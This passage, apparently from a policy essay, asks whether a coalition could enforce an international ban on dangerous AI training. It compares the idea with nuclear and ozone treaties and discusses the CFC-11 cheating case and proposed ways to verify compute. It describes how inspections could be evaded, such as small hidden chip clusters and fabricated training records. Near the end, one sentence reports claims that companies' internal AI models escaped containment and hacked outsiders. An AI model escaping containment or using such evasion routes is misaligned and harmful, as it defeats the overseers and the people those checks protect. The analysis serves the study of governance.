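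Exporters have also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It now has 48 members, which decide by consensus what to sell and under what conditions. Its rules are not legally binding, and each government enforces them through its own export laws.

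These controls slow a programme down but may not stop it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network of private companies. Suppliers also make exceptions for friendly states, as they did for India in 2008. In 2026 the Trump administration sent Congress a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia that a group of non-proliferation experts called flawed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back and Looking Ahead* (2026).

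Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme after several kinds of pressure at once. It had lived under sanctions for years and wanted to trade again. It began secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, around the time of the invasion of Iraq. In October, officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which made denial pointless. Gaddafi announced in December that he would abandon the programme, and American aircraft flew out key equipment the next month. The Iraq war, which the Bush administration credited, was probably only part of the reason, because Libya had been offering concessions since the 1990s.

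### Does this order depend on one powerful state?

Critics could fairly object that none of this is decentralised. Five states have a legal right to weapons that almost all other states have renounced, and one of the five did most of the enforcing. South Korea and Taiwan yielded to the United States because it could threaten to stop protecting them, which a committee of equal states could not have done.

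That is true of many of the successes, but not all. Argentina and Brazil, which had competing nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other, and both later joined the treaty. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet government told the United States, and several governments pressured South Africa into not testing there. The Soviet Union had drafted the treaty with the United States during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

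The United States also failed to keep the bomb from Pakistan, whose help it wanted against the Soviet army in Afghanistan in the 1980s, and from North Korea, which had Chinese support. The United States itself did some of the worst damage to the nuclear order by invading Iraq over a weapons programme that turned out not to exist and by leaving the Iran agreement, and nobody could penalise it for either. The nuclear order is best described as enforcement by a few strong states, one of them far more powerful than the rest, and it works well on countries that depend on those states.

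If an AI ban were modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and China would presumably claim the exemption that the treaty gives the five nuclear powers, and the rest of the world would promise to abstain. The treaty reduced the danger even though it left the largest arsenals in place, because a government can own nuclear weapons for decades without using them. If the dangerous step in AI is the experiment itself, a ban that exempted the two countries best able to run it would leave most of the danger in place.

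## Can members bring outsiders into line?

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nobody could force them to. An AI coalition would have the same problem, since a capable state that stayed outside could run the forbidden experiments without breaking any promise. If the members can't compel such a state to join, they have to make joining more attractive than staying out.

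### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994). In his models no third party enforces the treaty, and any country can stay out or leave.

To see the difficulty, suppose that ten countries each have a polluting industry. Closing it costs a country 2.5 but brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 1, so no country would do it alone. A coalition's members all close their industries if they gain as a group.

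| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 9 |

A coalition of three is stable because if one country left, the other two would lose by continuing and would stop too. In any larger coalition, the others would continue, so a country that leaves saves 2.5 and loses only 1. The ten countries could together gain 75 by cooperating fully, but the stable coalition produces a gain of only 22.5, nearly all of which goes to the seven outsiders.

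If closing the industry costs 8.5 instead, the stable coalition has nine members. But each member gains only 0.5, and even full cooperation would be worth just 15 in total. Voluntary coalitions therefore tend to be either small, or large but of little value.

If ten members threatened to reopen all their industries should anyone leave, they would probably not carry out the threat, because at a cost of 2.5, each of the remaining nine would lose 6.5 by doing so. Barrett's second model is a repeated game in which countries can make only threats they would not later want to renegotiate. Its conclusions are about as pessimistic as the first model's.

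### A penalty that grows with membership

Now suppose that members refuse to trade certain goods with outsiders, and that each broken trading relationship costs both countries 0.6. If m other countries have joined, the tenth country's choice is between

joining: (m + 1) − 2.5 − 0.6(9 − m)

staying out: m − 0.6m

| Other countries that have joined | Value of joining | Value of staying out |
|---|---|---|
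| 0 | −6.9 | 0 |
| 3 | −2.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 3.6 |

The first countries to join would lose heavily because they would cut off their trade with almost everyone. Once six others have joined, a country gains by joining, and each new member makes staying out less attractive. Barrett (1999) describes protecting the ozone layer as resembling the prisoner's dilemma in its basic form, but the trade penalty turns it into something like a stag hunt, in which each country does best to cooperate if enough others do.

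The penalty also lowers each member's payoff by 0.6 for every outsider, so the coalition would face the sanctioners' dilemma too. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

### How the ozone treaty got everyone to join

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift up to the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, and release chlorine that destroys ozone. DeSombre points out that governments started negotiating while both the harm and the cost of preventing it were uncertain. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required them to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments turned this into a ban on production, from 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones, with a few exemptions.

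The protocol could take effect only after at least eleven parties with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. They had done so by 1989, so the coalition was already large when it started to penalise outsiders. The nuclear test ban, by contrast, cannot take effect until dozens of named states have all ratified it.

From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members. They later stopped exporting CFCs to non-members and restricted imports of products containing them, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, the market open to outsiders shrank until they had little choice but to join, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Members also had a selfish reason to enforce these restrictions, because otherwise CFC factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and exported from there. Non-members that proved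 they were respecting the limits could keep trading. Members considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, but decided this was impractical.

China and India expected to need enormous numbers of refrigerators, and at first they stayed out of the treaty. In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In the ten-country example, a fourth country loses 1.5 by joining the coalition of three, but the original members gain 3 between them, so they could compensate it and still gain. Each member would rather the others paid, though, and the treaty's members still argue over the fund. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's small administrative office, they negotiated into the early hours in November 2026 before agreeing on $695 million for the next three years,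 including $335 million carried over.

Giving up CFCs was also fairly easy. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986 and expected to sell the substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controls would cost the United States about $21 billion over several decades, and that the benefits to the country would exceed $1 trillion even if it acted alone, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States, the leading CFC power, therefore hardly faced a prisoner's dilemma.

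The treaty now has 198 parties, including every member of the UN. They have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. In *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett treats the treaty as one of a few successes among many environmental treaties that changed little.

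Nobody can say exactly how much of the success came from the trade ban, because the fund and the substitutes arrived at about the same time. The ban probably mattered most to exporters such as South Korea, which expanded its CFC production while outside the treaty and then joined in 1992.

Similar penalties have worked elsewhere. Barrett and others describe two more cases in a 2024 article, *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, republished by the Institute of Directors. More than 99 per cent of the oil shipped by sea now travels in tankers that meet the standards of MARPOL, a treaty on pollution from ships. Tankers that fall short can't use members' ports, so they become less useful with each new member. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 includes a planned trade ban to enforce the ozone treaty's limits on hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate.

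### Somebody was making CFC-11

After every country had joined, the members still had to deal with cheating. The protocol has no international inspectors, and countries report their own production. According to those reports, the world had produced almost no CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, since 2006.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) measures CFC-11 at remote sites around the world. In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the gas's concentration had been falling only half as fast since 2012 as in the decade before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 tonnes (give or take 5,000), though changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the apparent rise.

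Old foam still contained more than a million tonnes of CFC-11, so the team considered whether the foam was leaking faster. The leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years. If the demolition of old buildings were the cause, emissions should have risen first in rich countries, but American emissions had fallen. The gap in CFC-11 concentrations between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened by half, which suggested a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall with those of industrial pollutants from eastern Asia. The team concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

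A month later, investigations by the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, pointed to eight factories in China, according to the UN's environment programme (UNEP, 2018). Chinese officials checked 19 foam companies. They found CFC-11 at one and were still investigating six, according to the EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*.

In May 2019 Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues published measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Working backwards from the winds that carried polluted air to the stations, they estimated that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This rise, which came mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces, made up at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The measurements could not show which industry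 was responsible, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*.

China's environment ministry was already acting against illegal producers but disputed the scale of the problem. Hou (2019) reports in *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used* that a centre under the ministry called large-scale use of CFC-11 in the country "impossible". The centre also said that officials had seized 84 tonnes of the chemical between 2010 and mid-2018, China Daily reported. That is about one per cent of a single year's excess from eastern China.

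China's government described its crackdown in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). Officials demolished three hidden factories, one of them behind a seafood workshop. They inspected 1,172 companies in late 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, then about $200,000. The ministry sent teams to watch all 16 plants whose by-products included carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. Ten companies offered informants rewards of up to 500,000 yuan. The government also planned its own atmospheric monitoring network.

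Emissions then fell sharply. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) gives these estimates, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (China) or 2014–2018 (world) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The global ranges overlap, but much of their uncertainty comes from how long CFC-11 survives in the air, which affects every year in the same way, so scientists know the changes better than the totals. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) put the one-year drop at 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000. A separate American-led network, AGAGE, found the same pattern. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that the region's emissions had returned to their earlier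 level. The region's decline accounted for 60 per cent of the global decline, give or take 30 percentage points.

Montzka and colleagues credit the decline to enforcement in China and elsewhere. That explanation is likely but hard to prove. Emissions of related chemicals suggest that production in eastern China was already falling during 2017 and 2018, so part of the decline may have come before the public accusation. The inspectors never found enough illegal production to explain the emissions. No one has located the rest of the global increase, because large parts of the world have no suitable monitoring stations.

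### Why the cheating stopped

Gas from a factory drifts across borders even if the factory is hidden behind a seafood workshop. Scientists in Hawaii, South Korea and Japan could therefore detect the violation without China's permission and publish data that others could check. Even so, the first report came more than five years after emissions began to rise.

The ozone layer could tolerate that delay. Montzka and colleagues estimate that the illegal production will add less than 2.5 per cent to the atmosphere's ozone-destroying chlorine, provided it does not resume. Foam containing the chemical will leak for decades, but the members prevented most of the damage by stopping the illegal production.

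The culprits also appear to have been companies saving money on foam, and their government gained little by protecting them. The government had a reputation to defend and police who could close a factory, so no other country had to impose sanctions. In the Soviet germ weapons programme, the state itself broke the rules, and years of protests achieved little. The CFC-11 case is therefore encouraging evidence that a coalition could stop an AI laboratory that broke the rules against its government's wishes, but much weaker evidence that it could stop a government that secretly ran the forbidden experiment itself.

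In a more recent case, detecting unreported emissions has not been enough to stop them. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a refrigerant. The Kigali Amendment requires members to destroy it as far as practicable, but the treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel found that actual emissions in 2023 exceeded reported ones by 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes. A study covered in Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* traced 40 per cent of emissions to eastern China. Yet in November 2026 the members agreed only to encourage voluntary data sharing and ask for more analysis. They also could not agree on new monitoring stations, even though the World Meteorological Organization had warned two months earlier that the existing network was shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network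 shrinks* (2026).

### Outsiders with more to gain

A trade penalty works only on a country that values the trade more than the forbidden activity. In the earlier example, the tenth country gains 3.9 by joining a coalition of nine. If the activity were worth an extra 4 to that country, it would stay out and accept isolation, roughly as North Korea did to get nuclear weapons. A government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant might do the same, although denying it AI chips could hinder the work itself as well as increase the penalty for staying out.

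An AI coalition would also struggle to reach the tipping point without both the United States and China. Few countries could afford to cut off trade with either of them, and an ultimatum from one to the other would probably look like economic warfare. If both joined, most other countries would have good reason to follow. Members could also share permitted AI systems with poorer countries, an incentive like the ozone fund that might ease concerns like Pakistan's about access to technology. These systems could meet many of companies' needs, as substitutes for CFCs did, but they would not satisfy a country that wants a military lead.

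Most countries could not carry out the largest training runs anyway, so they would give up almost nothing by promising not to. A ban could therefore have 190 signatories and still fail because one capable country had not joined.

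## Could the coalition see a forbidden AI experiment?

Scientists in Hawaii could detect illegal CFC production in China because the gas drifted across the Pacific. A training run gives off only heat, which all data centres produce. But a large run needs thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and usually hundreds of skilled people, and a coalition could try to track all three.

### Chips, buildings and people

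Chips are the most promising thing to track because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. It would be very hard to build a secret copy of this supply chain, but China is openly developing its own, and inspectors would have to cover that too.

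Chips already in use are a bigger problem. There were millions by 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they were (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024).

The largest data centres are hard to hide. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, an AI chip from 2022, draws about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can spot the construction, but they can't easily tell an AI data centre from any other kind. By one 2023 estimate, the world had about 500 data centres that used more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for nearly 8,000 H100s. A site with a few thousand AI chips would therefore not stand out by its power use alone.

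The coalition could also learn of a forbidden experiment from any of the people working on it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the contributors that companies had named for some well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. But the Soviet germ weapons programme stayed secret with far more staff, and companies will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

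### Finding out what the chips are doing

A coalition would have to verify that the work each operator declares is real and lawful, and that nobody is doing large amounts of undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will exploit the weakest check, so strengthening the others does little good.

Keeping track of known chips takes little new technology. Owners would register their chips, and inspectors would count them, check their serial numbers and install cameras to check that none are removed. But a full count doesn't show what the chips are computing. A data centre may be running an existing model for customers (inference), which would usually remain legal, or training a new one.

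One solution is for the chips to produce the evidence themselves. A feature called secure boot stops a chip from starting with unapproved software. The approved software could record which code and data produced a model, and sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip. Some leading chips already have the basic features, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used them in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such security technology made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers often can't fix a hardware flaw after the sale. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

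Inspectors could instead attach separate devices to existing chips. Some would record samples of the data passing between chips, and others would measure power use. Analysts would check whether these readings matched the work the operator had declared. Both governments could examine the devices beforehand, which is easier than examining an AI chip, but the devices would show only roughly what the chips were doing.

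A third method is to repeat some of the training. During training, the operator would save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data used between them. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, rerun the declared training from the saved copy at the start of each, and check whether the result closely matched the next saved copy. If 5 per cent of the intervals were false, 60 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false interval. Inspectors would also compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done in that time. Researchers still need better ways to detect training records fabricated to pass the test.

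Scher and Thiergart also favour restricting the connections between chips. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast links to one another but only slow links to the rest of the data centre. Each group could still run a model that answers questions in text, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. However, the slow links might prevent the chips from generating images or video, and a new training method that needed less communication could make the restriction useless.

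The methods that rely on people are the closest to ready. Inspectors could interview engineers, intelligence agencies could look for hidden projects, and governments could protect and reward whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees some of their employer's declarations and having them regularly meet inspectors in person, so that anyone who spots a false statement can safely report it. Nobody knows how well this would work against a government that chose its staff carefully and watched them closely.

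The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long it would take to design each method and put it into use.

| Method | What it would show | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and physical counts | Where the declared chips are | Under 1 year |
| Satellites, intelligence and whistleblowers | Signs of undeclared sites or work | Under 1 year |
| Chips that report their location | Whether chips have moved | 2–4 years |
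| Re-running samples of work | Whether declared training took place | 1–5 years |
| Data centre that both sides trust | Results of checks, without exposing the data | 1–6 years |
| Secure processor beside each AI chip | What the chip does, with the option of limiting it | 2–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart have little confidence in most of these figures, which assume that governments would act as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar overall conclusion in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on the work inside data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. However, they think engineers might design, build and install separate monitoring devices within months. A coalition formed tomorrow would probably have to rely on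 chip counts, intelligence and informants for its first few years.

### What the draft treaty would require

The draft treaty sets these limits on training a new model:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

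It also bans further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. These are strict limits. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the proposed ceiling. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

Under the draft, anyone with more computing capacity in one place than 16 H100s (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep the chips in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. They would update the register at least every 90 days and normally give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

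The figure of 16 is based on how long a small cluster would take to do a given amount of computation. If 16 H100s ran fairly efficiently, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. The table applies the same assumptions to larger clusters and gives Scher and colleagues' views on how easy each size would be to find.

| H100s | Power, in megawatts | How easy to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
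|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.02 | Difficult | 2 years |
| 100 | 0.13 | Difficult | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 13 | Fairly easy | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 130 | Easy | 3 hours |

A cluster that outsiders might well miss could therefore exceed the ceiling in weeks or months. Satellites would be of limited use at this scale, so the coalition would depend on sales records, the chip register and informants to find such clusters.

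A low ceiling also requires very accurate monitoring of declared sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could perform about 8.5 × 10²³ operations a day. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of them, the remaining 5 per cent would be enough for a forbidden run in just over three weeks. The methods that Baker and colleagues examine are meant for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft's ceiling. The evidence that states could eventually verify a ban is much stronger for a high ceiling than for the one in the draft.

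The draft also has a political weakness, because the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. Any member could request a surprise inspection of a suspected site, and the country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if an executive council approved the inspection unanimously. At first, those two countries would be the council's only members. The chemical weapons ban gives no state such a veto. The draft does let both powers use their own intelligence services and see all the information the inspectorate collects. They might detect a hidden site that way, but they would have no right to enter it.

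### Why a fixed ceiling weakens

If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of r every year, a fixed ceiling T will after t years permit a model that would originally have required

T × rᵗ

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that r is about 3. Ho's study examined language models from 2012 to 2023, so the rate may have changed since. The table shows what happens to a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP after three years at several possible rates.

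| Yearly fall in compute needed | Original compute for the best model the ceiling permits | Ceiling needed to keep the same limit on ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 5-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²¹ |

At the middle rate, a legal run would produce a model that once took nine times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. At the fastest rate, the coalition would have to ban runs so small that anyone can do them without permission under the current draft.

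Small clusters would also become more dangerous. After three years of threefold yearly improvement, 16 H100s could train a model in 27 days that would once have taken them two years. The electricity needed would fall even faster, because chips were becoming about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year when Scher and Thiergart wrote. If both trends continued for three years, training a model of given ability would take about 1/110 as much electricity.

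Progress can also come suddenly. Ho and others estimate that the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. A comparable discovery could make the ceiling far too high almost overnight, and if a laboratory kept the discovery secret, no one else would know to lower the ceiling.

The draft lets the head of the coalition's technical body lower the ceiling immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. Similar bargaining over approval broke up many cartels, and the coalition might have to go through it every year. Inspectors would also have to look for smaller clusters each time the ceiling was lowered.

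Scher and colleagues conclude that the treaty must restrict research as well, so that the ceiling doesn't have to keep falling. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given level of ability indefinitely. They think verification could instead give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before the technology spreads. A compute ceiling alone could probably give them a few years. Doing more would depend on how well the coalition could control research, which is much harder to observe than a large training run.

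### Research is harder to see

AI systems that do AI research could use fully declared chips. Inspectors would see a legal data centre running an approved model, but would still have to find out what people were asking it to do. Scher and Thiergart describe how power use and other simple measurements might identify which model the chips are running. But these measurements look much the same whether a model is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity, and presumably also when it is designing its own successor. To tell the difference, inspectors or trusted software would have to examine the model's requests and answers, which could include private conversations and military secrets.

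The draft treaty concentrates on training partly because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think that existing models could obviously do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. AI has since become much better at research, which weakens that assumption. Scher and colleagues also warned that monitoring would get harder the longer governments waited.

The coalition could also require developers to train their models to refuse forbidden research. Scher and Thiergart think that, with a few years of work, this is probably feasible for models like those of 2024. They say it may be extremely difficult for much more capable systems, since getting such systems to follow any rule reliably is the problem that makes people want a ban.

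Ideas for better training methods are the hardest to detect. The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on more efficient AI chips and on training methods that could escape monitoring. Countries could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

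To enforce the bans, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The coalition would also track where people with relevant experience worked. Approved training runs could use only methods on an official list, so an unfamiliar method in the code might be a sign of forbidden research.

How practical this is depends on how many people the coalition would have to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Keeping in touch with them seems manageable. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. The draft's commentary accepts that a small project using a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and common hardware. The coalition could probably slow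 progress considerably by stopping open research, with its conferences, publications and large budgets, but it could not be confident of finding a small secret team.

Such restrictions might also be illegal in some countries. Since 1946, American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if they have never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violates freedom of speech. Restrictions on AI research would affect far more people than the nuclear rule does.

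### Secrets and sovereignty

A thorough inspector would want to examine an AI company's training methods and its models' parameters, which are its most valuable secrets. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have even more to hide. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that the risk of exposing such secrets could prevent an agreement even if both sides wanted one, unless inspections could reveal compliance and very little else.

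Harack and colleagues propose checking an operator's computations at a jointly built data centre. While the operator's chips are working, the system calculates a short code from the data they use. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the code, but any change to the data would produce a different code. The operator later brings the data to the joint data centre, where computers confirm that it matches the code. They then run the agreed tests and release only the results, such as whether a training run stayed below the ceiling. Both governments would supervise the building, and neither could take a copy of the data.

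The method depends on both sides trusting the computers in the building. Advanced chips are so complicated that an inspector can't check one completely without destroying it, and many companies are involved in making them. Nobody has yet built such a facility to a standard that rival intelligence services would accept. The method is still worth trying because it could protect secrets much better than sending foreign engineers to read a company's code.

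Military computing is a harder case. The draft treaty would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. This might persuade defence ministries to accept it, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at the sites it could most easily close to inspectors. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors could visit the data centres without seeing the equipment.

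Smaller countries would have their own reasons to object. Under the draft, a French or Indian laboratory that planned a run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Countries outside the treaty generally could not buy AI chips from members. Pakistan has warned the Security Council about safety measures that deny technology to others, and that warning would apply directly to this arrangement.

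China's past positions suggest it could object to the draft treaty on several grounds. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China called for equal rights to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back. During the test ban negotiations, it wanted inspections to be hard to start, and it objected to basing them on national intelligence because few countries could match American satellites. The test ban's high threshold for approving an inspection was partly a concession to China. The draft treaty relies heavily on national intelligence, so China could make the same complaint about it.

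In return, China would get substantial benefits under the draft. It would have the same vote and the same information as the United States. Sales of AI chips between members would normally go ahead, which would reverse the American export controls that Beijing resents. But sales of chipmaking machines would need approval from both countries, so Washington could still block them.

Taiwan would need a separate arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. That agreement has lasted for decades without requiring Beijing to recognise a government in Taipei.

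The United States might find the treaty even harder to accept. Scher and colleagues admit that the country would give up its lead in AI, which Bessent wants to keep. Chinese inspectors would work inside American data centres and could refuse to approve American training runs. That comes close to the "globalist scheme of control" that Kratsios rejected in September, although the United States would have the same rights over China.

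## Could the coalition stop a state that ran one anyway?

Detecting a forbidden AI experiment is of little use unless somebody can stop it in time. If the experiment gave the state running it a decisive lead or ended in catastrophe, other states might be unable to punish that state afterwards. The fear of later retaliation, which makes states comply in a repeated game, would then not deter them.

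### How long the coalition would have

Enforcement has to fit inside the breakout time, which is the time a defector needs from starting the forbidden work to gaining what it seeks:

detection + judgement + response < breakout time

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. Suppose it took 10²⁸ FLOP, ten thousand times the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. The table shows how long such a run would take, under the same assumptions about H100 chips as before. In the last column, better methods have cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year for three years.

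| H100s available to the defector | Breakout time today | After three years of better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32 years | 14 months |
| 100,000 | 3 years | 6 weeks |
| 1,000,000 | 4 months | 4 days |

The coalition has this time only because the ceiling is so far below the dangerous level. If the coalition allowed runs almost as large as a dangerous one, a defector could do most of the work legally and need only a few more days to finish.

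Under the draft, an accused member has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's council then approves an inspection, the member has 24 hours to admit inspectors, so the process can take about six days even if the council decides at once. Inspectors could arrive in time to interrupt a four-month run, but a four-day run would already be over. Scher and colleagues accept that the five-day limit may need to be shortened.

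Judgement is the easiest stage to shorten, because states can do part of it in advance. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two countries agree beforehand on warning signs, such as a jump in chip use or in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. When the signs appeared, developers would have to slow down or pause specified work. This would help the coalition avoid an argument during a crisis. But faster verdicts are more likely to be wrong, and the invasion of Iraq showed how much damage a wrong verdict can do.

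If AI systems can do AI research on their own, a defector may not need one enormous training run, and the table would overstate the time available. David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft treaty, thinks going from fully automated research to superintelligence could take days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most projections put it at months to years.

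Recent events give some support to the shorter estimates. Wagman reports that Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 partly because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development. Before that month's meeting between Trump and Xi, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, described "alarmingly rapid advancements", including cases in which companies' internal models had escaped containment and hacked outsiders. None of this shows how long the last step would take, but a coalition that counted on having years would be taking a large risk.

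### One chance to stop it

Suppose that a successful experiment is worth G to the defector, that being stopped costs it S, and that the coalition has a chance q of stopping it. Cheating is then worth (1 − q)G − qS, and a state does at least as well by complying if

q ≥ G / (G + S)

If G is nine times S, the coalition needs a 90 per cent chance of stopping the experiment. In the basic repeated game, inspectors needed only an 11 per cent chance of catching a cheat in each period.

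The coalition also has to detect the experiment in time, reach the right verdict and act on it. If it has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at each stage, it will stop the experiment only 86 per cent of the time. To reach 90 per cent overall, it needs about 96.5 per cent at each stage.

A heavier penalty allows a lower q. A coalition with only an 80 per cent chance of stopping the defector must impose a penalty at least a quarter as large as the prize, which is difficult if the prize is world dominance. If the defector merely ends up back where it started, S is close to zero and the coalition has to be almost certain of success. The defector could also try again. With a 90 per cent chance of being stopped each time, it would be more likely than not to succeed within seven attempts. The coalition therefore also has to take away or destroy the means to repeat the experiment.

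### When the experiment may destroy its maker

So far the only thing a defector has to fear is the coalition. Now suppose there is a chance r that a completed experiment brings a disaster that costs the defector D. The prize becomes

(1 − r)G − rD

The prize falls to zero once r reaches G / (G + D), which is 0.5 if the disaster would be as bad as success would be good (G = D). A government that believed r was that high would have no reason to cheat, even if nobody was watching.

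The table uses the earlier example, in which G is nine times S, and assumes that if the coalition stops the experiment, it does so before any disaster.

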